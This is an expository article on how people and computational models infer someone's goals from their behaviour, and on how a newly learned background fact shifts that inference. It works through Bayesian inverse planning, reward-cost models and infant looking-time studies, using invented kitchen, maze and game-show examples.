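# How new information about a person changes what their behaviour says about their goals

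## The question and the ideas it rests on

Goal inference is the everyday act of working out people's goals from their behaviour. Cognitive scientists study how people do this, and some write computer programs meant to reproduce people's judgments. In many experiments, the observer sees little more than a short stretch of behaviour. Outside the laboratory, observers usually also know something about the person or learn it later, and what they learn can change which goal the behaviour seems to serve.

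*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who catches a few glimpses of a friend fumbling about in a dark kitchen. The friend could be after a glass of water, the light switch or a lost set of keys. Then the observer hears that the friend often gets hungry around midnight and hides chocolate on the top shelf of the pantry, which makes it look like the friend is looking for the chocolate.

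The observer's information has changed but the behaviour has not, so the question is where the new information enters the observer's reasoning and how much it should change the judgment. The observer is the person or program that watches or reads about the behaviour and judges its goal. The agent is the person whose behaviour is being judged. A background fact is a statement in words about the agent or the surroundings that the behaviour itself does not show.

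When an observer learns a new fact about a person, their judgment of that person's goals should move to where it would have been if they had known the fact from the start. The order of the evidence makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, as long as the fact is certain and its being mentioned reveals nothing else. Real observers may not meet this standard.

### Many goals fit the same movements

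In *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, who study how infants understand action, describe a friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, warm or cool the cup, measure the water or just play with it. Filling the cup may also be a step toward drinking. The pouring alone may not show which goal the friend has. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, meaning that we see an effect and must infer its cause, but too many causes fit. Vision has the same problem, since endlessly many arrangements of objects cast the same image on the eye. The visual system relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above, which are usually but not always true. Goal inference also needs assumptions, and its answers are only as reliable as those assumptions.

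Watching a movement more closely is of limited help in working out its goal. *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding* (Bianco, Finisguerra and Urgesi, 2024) gives the example of someone walking up to a half-open door. The person may reach for the handle in the same way whether they mean to open the door or close it. Noise outside suggests they want to close it, while a hot room suggests they want to open it. Earlier studies had found that people who see only a reach toward a bottle guess the purpose of the reach barely better than chance.

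Bianco and colleagues used videos from an earlier study in which a child reached for an apple or a glass, either to eat or drink or to offer it to another child. During a familiarisation phase, the colour of the dish or tablecloth went with one of the two intentions 80% of the time. In the test, the colours no longer predicted the intention, and participants saw only a fragment of each reach. They were still better at identifying the intention when it matched the colour's old association, even in fragments where the finished grasp made the intention clear. Expectation therefore did more than fill in for missing evidence, and it persisted after it had stopped being useful.

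How much expectation matters depends on the goal. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, cut films of hand movements short and made some intentions more frequent than others (in the simplest experiment, one occurred 55% of the time and the other two 22% each). Participants relied on these frequencies more when the film showed less. They also did so more when the goal belonged to a whole sequence of actions, or to a game with another player, than when it was simply to lift or turn an object. This makes sense because the same series of movements can belong to several larger plans, while a lift can be recognised from the movement itself. Getting chocolate at midnight is one of these larger plans, so a fact about the person can make a large difference to which goal we infer.

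### Theory of mind and efficient action

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced this definition when discussing what chimpanzees might infer about others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them allows predictions.

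Inferring a person's goal from their actions requires some idea of how goals produce actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a principle of rationality, which holds that agents tend to choose the actions that will most efficiently get them what they want, given what they believe. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) argues that one-year-olds already use a simpler version that leaves out beliefs and includes only the action, the end state and the constraints of the situation. An observer can use the principle in reverse by asking which goal would have made the actions a sensible plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned that idea into a mathematical model and tested it on people.

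Their first experiment illustrates the principle. Sixteen participants looked down on a simple maze in which an "alien", drawn as a small circle, moved toward one of three marked goals. When the wall in its way was solid, the shortest route to both A and B went around it, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, taking the same route was evidence against B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

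Csibra and Gergely point out that, under this assumption, an observer who knows too little about the constraints on the agent or the situation may infer the wrong goal. Feeling along the pantry wall for a minute looks inefficient if the light is on but sensible if the room is dark. Many background facts matter because they help the observer work out what the efficient action would have been.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

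Three terms from probability theory describe the parts of this inference. The prior is how probable each goal is before the observer takes the behaviour into account. The likelihood is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the agent had a given goal. The posterior is how probable each goal is after the observer takes the behaviour into account. Using Bayes' rule, the observer calculates it by multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one.

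The likelihood is easy to confuse with the posterior. A person who wants the chocolate will very probably reach for the top shelf, so the likelihood is high. The posterior probability that a person reaching for the top shelf wants chocolate may still be low, because the plates may be up there too. A goal ends up more probable than the alternatives when it was plausible to begin with and would also have led to this behaviour.

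The friend's midnight hunger raises the prior probability that they are looking for food, before anyone has seen what happens in the kitchen. The hiding place instead changes the likelihood, since a friend looking for chocolate should now check the top shelf and not the drawers.

A new fact can also weaken an explanation without being evidence against it in itself. Suppose a guest leaves a dinner before dessert, and the host wonders whether some remark gave offence. The host then learns that the guest's last train goes at ten. The train time is not in itself evidence about the guest's feelings, but offence becomes less likely because the train is enough to explain the early exit. This is called explaining away: one explanation weakens when another sufficient one becomes known. It can happen even when the explanations are compatible, since the guest may have taken offence and also had a train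 to catch. If the guest would have left for the train whatever anyone said, the exit carries no information about offence, and the host's suspicion should return to its level before the guest got up, but no lower.

### Seeing more and learning a fact

Watching a person for longer and learning a fact about them can both change an observer's judgment of their goal, but in different ways. In the wall experiment, participants were unsure at the start of a path and grew more confident as the agent walked, most sharply when it passed the wall and stepped toward A or B. Each step gave them more evidence.

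A background fact may change what the observer should have expected from each goal all along, without adding a step to the behaviour. The observer then has to weigh the old steps again. In the 2025 experiments of Ying and colleagues, a player in a maze collects coloured keys, opens doors of the same colour and tries to reach one of four gems. In one clip the player walks a few steps up and turns right. Participants who had read that each key opens only one door favoured gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer blue keys on the left. Others watched the same clip after reading that keys can be reused. They found gems A and B almost equally likely, because the blue key at the top right would now open both blue doors on the way to A.

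The result compares two separate groups of people, so it does not show one group changing its mind. This distinction should not matter for an ideal reasoner, but in practice an observer who has already settled on gem B may not go back over the steps.

### Why the facts come in words

An observer might need to watch for many nights to learn that someone habitually gets hungry at midnight. They cannot see chocolate behind a pantry door, and a rule about keys may have no visible effect until somebody uses a key twice. A sentence can convey any of these facts immediately. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, point out that language can describe mental states (Annie badly wants a toy in the living room) and hidden features of the world (the cupboard she is trying to open is locked), as well as actions.

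They used this principle to write a set of scenes about a game show in which contestants fetch keys to reach trophies. Suppose the bronze trophy is behind a red door, the gold and silver ones are behind a green door, and Alice picks up a red key. If keys fit doors of their own colour, Alice is after the bronze. If a key opens any door except one of its own colour, she is after the gold or silver instead.

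*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) compared inferences about a team's goal with and without the team's verbal instructions. With the instructions, the inferences reached the true goal much faster, and the team's actions resolved the remaining ambiguity. But an instruction is slightly different from the remark about the chocolate, because an agent gives it in pursuit of the goal, so it is itself behaviour. The remark isn't about what the friend is doing tonight, so the observer has to work out how it is relevant.

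### How studies measure the judgment

Participants usually rate every candidate goal numerically. In the gem mazes they rated each gem from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the four ratings to add up to one. The game-show participants rated each trophy from 1 to 7. Ratings can show changes that a forced choice would miss, because a new fact may take an observer from being nearly certain that the goal is gem B to thinking it only slightly more likely than the others.

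Researchers then average the ratings over participants and correlate the averages with a model's predictions. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), a program called GenEA reached a correlation of 0.88. Participants either saw an action and judged which of two final arrangements the agent intended, or saw the arrangement and judged the action.

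Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose predictions vary only half as much as people's ratings can still score a perfect 1. This is a problem when the question is how far a judgment should move. A high correlation may also reflect easy material. In the wall experiment, the best model of Baker and colleagues correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule that used only the agent's latest step reached 0.96, because in most clips that step pointed at the goal. The model and the rule gave different predictions in clips where the latest step fitted goals A and B equally well and only the earlier detour around the wall favoured A. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in those clips, as the model predicted, while the rule predicted roughly equal ratings.

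People also disagree with each other, so an average over twenty of them is uncertain. Researchers therefore report a noise ceiling, which they calculate by splitting the participants into two halves and measuring how well one half's averages predict the other's. For the gem mazes, the ceiling was between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the rules.

Calling the split-half correlation a "ceiling" is misleading, because a model can exceed it. Each half of the participants gives a noisier average than the whole group, and the split-half correlation compares two of these noisy averages, whereas a model's prediction has no sampling noise. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one language model's predictions about ideological differences correlated 0.47 with half of the human respondents, while the two halves correlated only 0.35 with each other. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues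 (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, discuss the same statistics for brain recordings and warn that researchers often mistake the split-half figure for the highest correlation a model could reach. The usual correction is the square root of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. For the maze figures of 0.73 and 0.80, that gives about 0.92 and 0.94. If those figures are uncorrected, a model at 0.78 predicts as well as half of the participants do and could still improve a good deal.

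A model can match people and still be wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which equals people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also reproduces their doubts and mistakes. In its study, human participants answered questions from nine AI benchmarks and agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average.

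The gem mazes have no official answers. Their designers hold that probabilistic judgments about other minds have no ground truth, and they score models by how closely they match people's judgments. That is reasonable for studying how people judge, but the friend in the kitchen did have a goal, and observers can be wrong about it. If most of them wrongly attribute the fumbling to drunkenness, a model that agrees with them will correlate highly with their judgments and also be wrong about the friend. Even the best guess from the evidence can be wrong, since the evidence may point to chocolate when the friend is looking for the fuse box.

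## How an observer gets from actions to goals, and where a new fact enters

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs a likelihood for every candidate goal, such as the probability that someone who only wants water would drag a chair across the kitchen. Inverse planning derives these likelihoods by assuming that people pursue their goals sensibly. The observer works out what a sensible person with each goal would do here, then compares that with what the friend did. The observer could instead count what people with each goal did in the past, but that would take a lot of data, and the counts might not apply to an unfamiliar kitchen.

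*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used this method to infer an agent's goal and to predict its behaviour after the constraints on it changed. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) gave an early account of the method under its current name. The 2009 paper with the wall experiment set out the mathematics in full and tested the method in three experiments.

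### From a goal to actions, and back again

The observer first takes one goal and gives each action open to the agent a score, Q, which is the action's value for someone with that goal. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, each step subtracts one unit until the agent arrives (a diagonal step subtracts a little more), so Q is higher for an action that begins a shorter route. Standing still also takes away one unit, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving.

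The next step turns scores into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The vertical bar means "given", and exp is the exponential function, which turns differences in score into ratios of probability. Researchers call this the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the best action. If one route is two steps longer than another, the agent is about 55 times as likely to start on the shorter route when β is 2, but only 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.5.

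Finally, the observer works backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to rescale the results to add up to one. Because the probabilities multiply, weak evidence builds up quickly. Four actions that are each three times as likely under one goal as under another favour the first goal by 81 to 1.

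The two values of β above come from the 2009 paper. In its first experiment, people judged the alien's goal as the path unfolded, and the best model fitted their ratings most closely with β at 2. In the second, people saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point, and the best value fell to 0.5. The second experiment's instructions also added that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that this sentence made people expect more erratic aliens, but people may simply have found it harder to judge a goal in retrospect. If the sentence was responsible, it is a background fact that weakens all the evidence at once, because a lower β brings the likelihoods under different goals closer together.

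### Rewards and costs

The maze model starts from an agent that already has a goal, and doesn't explain why the agent picked that goal or why it moved at all. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people see one another as weighing rewards against costs. A plan's utility is the reward of its outcome minus the total cost of its actions. An agent tends to choose the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. The choice is again noisy, especially when two plans are close in utility. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs that would have produced the behaviour.

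So how much an action reveals depends on the effort it takes. Someone who crosses the room for chocolate may like it a lot or hardly at all, but someone who drives across town for it at midnight must want it badly. A refusal reveals more when the effort is small. Refusing to cross the room shows that the person doesn't much want chocolate, while refusing to drive across town shows very little.

People weigh how much they want something against how hard it is to get, so learning about one changes what an observer should infer about the other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. Five-year-olds who knew that one puppet much preferred crackers picked that puppet as the one who couldn't climb, though neither had tried to climb.

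An observer can often split the same behaviour into rewards and costs in more than one way. A person walking up a hill may want the view, or may enjoy the walk and not care about the view. The proposed solution is that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another reading only when that one fails. This is plausible, but it means the observer's answer rests partly on an assumption that the behaviour cannot confirm.

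Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also say that their model describes how people think others decide, and that real decisions often break the rules of utility theory. The model could therefore describe an observer's reasoning correctly even if the agent didn't decide that way.

### Where a fact can enter

A background fact can change any of seven things in this calculation. In the kitchen, they might be:

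- the prior over goals: the friend often gets hungry around midnight
- the rewards: the friend would do almost anything for dark chocolate
- the costs: the friend has a bad back, so moving furniture hurts
- the rules of the environment: the kitchen tap doesn't run after eleven
- the agent's beliefs: the friend thinks there is chocolate left, but someone has eaten it
- the available actions: a flatmate has taken the biscuit tin to work
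- how far the agent plans: the friend is half asleep and thinks only about the next step

The first two are closely related. Hunger makes a snack a more probable goal and worth more effort. In the simple formula, hunger can only change the prior, while in the cost-reward version it can change the reward and so affect how far the friend would go. A statement of the goal enters most directly through the prior. McDonough et al. (2025) found that such statements shifted the point where people reported seeing a reaching hand disappear toward the object that best suited the goal, and that the shift was more robust when the reach was ambiguous.

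It helps to know what else a person could have done, which is why the missing biscuit tin matters even though the friend never touched it. Suppose someone looking for a snack would open the tin 80% of the time, drag the chair to the tall cupboard 10% of the time and do something else the remaining 10%. Without the tin, the other two actions keep their proportions under the softmax rule, so the chair goes from 10% to 50%. Dragging the chair is now much better evidence of hunger.

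Rules work similarly, because they determine what each action achieves. In the game-show scenes with coloured keys, Ying and colleagues used a program that turned sentences about the layout and rules into a formal description of the course before it considered any goals. They say their 2025 program also builds a separate description of the person, which can include goals, rewards, costs, beliefs and what the person can see.

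An observer has to account for a person's beliefs as well as their goals, because people act on what they believe about the world. In the 2009 mazes, the alien was assumed to see everything, so the observer didn't have to infer its beliefs. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of an action depends on the agent's goal and on the state the agent believes the world is in, and the observer infers the goal and the belief together. Suppose someone ate the chocolate this afternoon. The chair is then a much weaker sign that the friend wants a snack if the friend knows the chocolate is gone, but just as good a sign as before if the friend doesn't know.

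The last place a new fact can enter is the agent's ability to plan, which is easy to overlook because most models hold it fixed. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses the same softmax formula to infer that ability. Its simulated agents pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. Some look one step ahead and others two or three, and they remember only the last few rewards they have seen. The researchers compare trees by how much an observer could expect to learn about the agent from its choices, because in some environments agents with different abilities behave alike. In those environments, an observer would learn more from being told how far the agent plans than from watching it.

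A single sentence about a person can also affect several parts of the formula. A bad back makes the chair harder to move, but it also suggests that the friend came down for painkillers. Learning that the friend hid chocolate on the top shelf tells the observer where the chocolate is and that the friend likes it enough to hide it. The formula doesn't specify which of these effects to include, so the observer has to decide using background knowledge about back pain and chocolate.

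### The kitchen in numbers

The following figures are invented. The friend drags a chair to the tall cupboard, and the observer considers three goals: a snack, a glass of water and a torch. Before the chair moves, the observer gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of dragging the chair there is 0.10 for someone who wants a snack or the torch, and 0.02 for someone who wants water.

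Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.03 for the snack, 0.01 for water and 0.02 for the torch. These add up to 0.06, so the posterior for the snack is 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or 0.50. Water was the most probable goal before the chair moved and is now the least probable.

The observer then learns one or more facts. Learning that the person is hungry at midnight changes the priors to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Learning that there is chocolate on the top shelf changes only the likelihood of moving the chair for someone who wants a snack, from 0.1 to 0.6, and for simplicity leaves the priors unchanged. Learning that the person moves that chair every night, whatever the reason, makes the likelihood the same for all three goals.

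| What the observer knows besides the chair | Snack | Water | Torch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Hungry at midnight | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Chocolate on the top shelf | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both of these | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moves that chair every night | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

(Rows may not add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

The nightly habit doesn't fit the theory well, because Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set habits aside and deal only with intentional choices. A habitual movement is not a choice made for tonight's goal. The formula can still represent the habit by making the likelihoods equal. Their common value, whether 0.95 or 0.5, doesn't matter because it cancels when the observer divides by the total.

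### What a good revision looks like

The order in which an observer learns the facts should not affect the final probability, because the same factors are multiplied either way. If the observer learns about the hunger first, the probability of the snack rises from 0.50 to 0.79 and then to 0.96. If the observer learns about the chocolate first, it rises to 0.86 and then to the same 0.96. In practice, people's judgements are sometimes affected by the order.

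One reason may be that the two facts require the observer to remember different things. To take account of the hunger, the observer can multiply each old posterior by the ratio of its new prior to its old one. This doubles the snack's share, multiplies water's by 0.6 and halves the torch's, which gives the snack a probability of 0.79 after rescaling. An observer who had forgotten the chair could still make this correction, given the old posteriors and both sets of priors. The hiding place changes what the chair meant, so an observer who remembers only a conclusion about the friend can't use it to reinterpret what the friend did.

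How much a fact should change the judgment also depends on what else the observer knows. The chocolate on the top shelf is strong evidence if the friend doesn't routinely move the chair, but if the friend moves it every night regardless, the chocolate's location adds nothing and the probability of the snack goal stays at 0.30. Facts can also overlap. "Hungry at midnight" and "always raids the kitchen late" may describe the same habit, and an observer who raised the prior separately for each would count that habit twice.

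A new fact can strengthen the evidence, as the hiding place does. Moving the chair was five times as likely if the goal was a snack as if it was water, and the hiding place makes it thirty times as likely. A fact can also reverse the evidence. Suppose the friend has moved the snacks to a drawer and the glasses to the top shelf, so that the likelihood of moving the chair becomes 0.01 for a snack and 0.10 for each of the other goals. The probability of a snack then drops to 0.04, below the 0.30 it had before the chair moved, and the probability of water rises to 0.68. Finally, a fact can cancel the evidence and return the observer to the priors, as the nightly habit does here and the last train did for the guest who left dinner early.

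A fact that multiplies the likelihoods under every goal by the same factor should change nothing. If it doubled all three, to 0.20, 0.04 and 0.20, the snack's probability would stay at 0.50. But a fact that makes the action easier by the same amount for every goal can change the result. For example, felt pads on the chair would make it easier to drag for any purpose. Under the softmax rule, the same saving in effort multiplies the odds of dragging the chair by the same factor for each goal. If that factor is ten, the likelihoods become about 0.53, 0.17 and 0.53, and the snack's probability falls slightly, to 0.45, because the easier the chair is to move, the less moving it indicates about the person's goal.

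### Agents who make mistakes

An obvious weakness of inverse planning is that people do not plan well. The formula allows for this through β, but β covers only random slips that are independent of one another. Someone who leaves home without their keys makes one mistake and then walks sensibly to the bus stop. If their goal is to be out with the keys, then under the softmax rule every step counts as a new slip. If each slip has a one-in-ten chance, ten in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, yet forgetting one's keys is ordinary. An observer could lower β until the walk looked less strange, but would then learn less from everything else the person did.

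*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single source of noise with three. The simulated agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear". It can plan badly, because it searches only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. It can also carry out a good plan wrongly. The observer still uses Bayes' rule, but now considers which mistakes would explain the actions under each goal.

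The clearest test used a maze with three gems. The agent wanted the red gem, which was behind two doors, and each key worked only once. It used a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and so locked itself out. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it could no longer reach it. The new model made the same inference. The softmax model instead lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised that of the yellow gem, which the agent could reach without any keys, because using the key then was a bad way to get the red gem for a planner that considers everything in advance.

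The new model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.87 across all sixteen maze films (18 people) and 0.86 in a second task (27 people), where an agent spelled words with lettered blocks. In the mazes, models with only random action errors did slightly better than the new model on films where the agent took a few false steps. In the spelling task, the softmax model also did well on planning mistakes, perhaps because the agent corrected them within one or two actions. Separating the kinds of mistake therefore matters most when one error shapes a long stretch of sensible-looking behaviour. The researchers designed the films to contain these mistakes, so the results do not show how often they matter in everyday life.

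People did not need to understand a mistake to infer the goal behind it. In the same study, participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the maze films and 70% of the spelling films that had one, but they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time. As a background fact, "bad at this" is too vague, because the observer should expect fumbled movements from a clumsy friend and forgotten steps from a distracted one. A distracted friend who goes to the cupboard without the chair could still be going for the chocolate.

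### The cost of simulating plans

Another objection is that the observer has to plan on the agent's behalf for every goal and every step, which nobody could do in the second or so it takes to understand someone. Dubey and colleagues note that the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. Baker and colleagues concede that optimal planning is computationally intractable when the agent is unsure about the world. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, use the mathematics of computational difficulty to study the puzzle of how people infer goals so quickly.

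One way to reduce the computation is to assume that the agent plans only a few steps ahead. The observer then has to simulate only those steps and can extend the plan as the action continues. The same assumption also makes the model more realistic about mistakes. A 2020 algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search works this way, and Alanqary and colleagues used it for their mazes. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) applies it to infer goals and beliefs together.

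van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) look for the answer in the situation. Working on communication, they argue that the conditions under which a model's calculations become manageable are candidate explanations of how people communicate so fast. In a kitchen with one tall cupboard and two plausible goals, there may not be much to calculate.

People may also use shortcuts. The crude rule that the goal is whatever the agent last moved toward did almost as well as the full model in the first wall experiment, and it takes almost no effort to apply. But the rule ignores background facts, so an observer who relied on it alone would give the same answer before and after hearing about the chocolate.

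### Goals the observer has not thought of

The results also depend on which goals the observer considers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated goal can always fit the behaviour better than a simple one. For example, a person who wanders on the way home could have wanted to visit every spot along the path. Bayes' rule makes the observer less likely to favour such goals if they start with lower priors, because adding a stop then makes a goal more probable only if the better fit outweighs the lower prior.

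Their results show how much the list of possible goal types matters. When people looked back at a finished path, their judgments correlated 0.95 with a model in which the alien could change its goal, but only 0.58 with one in which it could have a stop on the way. In a third experiment, 23 people saw aliens take detours and predicted their route from a new starting point. This time the model with stops reached 0.96, the one with changing goals 0.54, and one with a single fixed goal about zero. In each experiment, the type of goal that best matched people's responses also best explained the aliens' paths, so an observer could have chosen it from the evidence. That is a defence against the charge of choosing the list to suit the data, but the observer would still have been choosing from the few types that the researchers had thought of.

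In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave participants no list of goals to choose from. They showed 100 people someone stacking lettered blocks and asked them to type the word they thought the person was spelling. The blocks in each scene could make between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' model proposes a few words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's actions. For example, if the stacked letters spell "ink", the model can propose "pink". If the person then puts the T on top of the P, the model discards "pink", because someone spelling that word would not cover the P.

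The model matched people best when it kept just two candidate words at a time. Its overlap with their guesses was 0.35 on a scale where identical guesses score 1, compared with 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word. Guesses from one half of the participants overlapped with those from the other half by 0.44. The two-word model's advantage is small, but it considered far fewer words. Like people, it also tended to hold on to a wrong word suggested by the first moves, while the model that considered every word was much less certain early on.

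An observer who considers only a few goals may have to add another when a new fact arrives. A goal that is not on the list has in effect a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. Suppose the observer of the kitchen learns that the smoke alarm above the tall cupboard has been beeping all evening. Stopping the noise was not one of the three original goals, so an observer who only adjusted those would still be choosing between the snack, the water and the torch. If the observer adds the alarm with an invented prior of 0.3, the priors of the other three shrink in proportion to make room. If someone who wanted to stop the noise would drag the chair there with probability 0.8, the posterior probability is 0.85 for the alarm and 0.07 for the snack.

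## Facts about the surroundings, and whether the person knows them

Facts about a place affect what an observer can infer about a person's goals, because they determine how much effort each goal takes. A locked door makes the room behind it harder to reach, and a key on the floor makes the room easier to reach if it fits the lock. An observer who learns something new about the place may find that a step that looked wasteful was necessary, or that one that looked sensible was pointless.

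Psychologists tested this idea on infants, who can't yet follow an explanation but can see a wall.

### The same detour with and without a barrier

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small ball jumped over a rectangle and touched a large ball on the other side. After the infants had watched this repeatedly, the rectangle disappeared. In one test film the small ball made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large ball.

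These infants looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path, as if they had expected the ball to take the shorter route once it was open. Novelty doesn't explain this, because infants usually look longer at something new, and the straight path was the new movement. A second group had seen the same jump, but with the rectangle standing behind the small ball from the start, where it blocked nothing and gave the ball no reason to jump. Wik (2021) recounts in *Teleological Stance* that this group looked at the two test films for about the same time.

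An example with invented numbers shows why the barrier matters. Suppose an observer initially considers two goals equally likely: reaching the large ball, and jumping for fun. A ball that likes jumping jumps 90% of the time, whatever is in front of it. A ball that wants to reach the large ball has to jump if there is a barrier. Without a barrier, jumping adds two steps, and with β at 2 the ball would jump less than 2% of the time. The probability that the ball wants to reach the large ball is therefore 0.53 after one jump over the barrier, but 0.02 after the same jump over empty space.

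The first figure is only just above a half because a playful ball would have jumped too. The barrier keeps the jump from being evidence against the goal, but it doesn't show what the goal is. Gergely and colleagues think the infants identified the goal because the ball kept ending up in the same place.

In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra, Gergely and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ball that gave no sign of moving by itself. Nine-month-olds and one-year-olds still looked longer at the unnecessary jump, though six-month-olds did not.

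The location of an object can matter in the same way as a barrier. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes a study by Woodward and Sommerville in which one-year-olds watched a hand touch a transparent box, open it and take out a toy. The researchers then swapped the toys in the two boxes. Infants looked longer when the hand went to the same box as before, which now held the other toy. For a different group of infants, the toys were in front of the boxes, so the hand could take one without opening a box. These infants also saw the hand touch a box and take the toy, but they formed no particular expectation about which box it would touch next.

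Infants also seem to notice when a person's hands are busy. In another study that Csibra reviews, an adult switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most 14-month-olds who watched her later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only a minority did. The blanket explained why she had used her head, and the infants, whose hands were free, did not have the same reason to use theirs.

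These experiments rely on small differences in looking time, and researchers have long argued about how far to trust them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues combined 76 studies of how 1,899 infants understand objects and people in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024). On average, infants looked about two seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one. The standardised effect was small (0.29), and one of two tests suggested that publication bias had inflated it. But the effect was not just a liking for new sights, since the two varied with different factors. For example, infants who had lost more interest during the first phase reacted more strongly to a new sight but not to an unexpected event.

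Wik looked only at studies of efficient action and found an effect of 0.43 across 36 conditions in which the agent had at first acted efficiently. Wik found no reliable effect in 17 control conditions, like the one with the rectangle behind the ball, and also found signs of publication bias.

It is less clear why infants in the control conditions expect nothing in particular. Csibra proposes that they never saw the jump as directed at a goal, because it was not an efficient way to get anywhere. Liu and Spelke (2017) suggest that infants may instead have stopped making predictions about an agent that seemed irrational, or may have found it harder to learn what the height of the jump was related to. The experiments therefore give better evidence that a barrier makes a detour understandable to infants than that infants draw a definite conclusion without one.

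### Inferring a hidden goal or a hidden obstacle

Csibra notes that if an action is efficient, an observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints of the place can often work out the third. In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003), Csibra, Biro and colleagues tested two such inferences.

In the first, a big ball followed a small one that slipped through a narrow gap. The big ball went around the barriers and continued in the small one's direction, and the film ended before it caught up. When the researchers widened the gap, one-year-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. In a version that showed what happened next, they looked longer if the big ball passed the small one and kept going. They seem to have inferred that the big ball wanted to catch the small one, though they had never seen it do so.

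In the second experiment, a screen hid the space under a jumping ball. When the screen was removed, infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it, as if they had inferred an obstacle from the jump. Nine-month-olds did not show the same pattern in either experiment.

Adults make the second kind of inference too. If a friend takes a high step at the same spot each time they cross a dark kitchen to the sink, there is probably something on the floor. An observer who doesn't know where the friend is going has less reason to think so, because the high step could be part of a dance.

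### Rules given in words

In a 2023 study, Ying and colleagues tested how people use written rules in a game show where Alice is after one of three trophies. They wrote 18 scenarios of four types. In the first type, any key opens any door. In the second, a key opens only doors of its own colour, and in the third, only doors of a different colour. The fourth type has no doors, and the text gives directions and the distances in steps.

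The researchers recruited 46 people online. Each read seven scenarios of one type and rated how likely Alice was to be heading for each trophy. They had to wait 45 seconds before answering, or 90 seconds for the scenarios with distances. The researchers excluded six people who disagreed with the majority about the likeliest trophy in at least five of their seven scenarios. These people had probably misread the rules, but excluding them also makes agreement among participants look stronger.

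In the earlier course, Alice picks up a red key. The bronze trophy is behind a red door, and the other two trophies are behind a green one. Suppose a green key was equally close, all three trophies were equally likely at first, and contestants who need a particular key take it 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the three rules come from the study.

| Rule | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
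| Any key opens any door | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Keys open doors of the same colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Keys open doors of a different colour | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

(Rows may not add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

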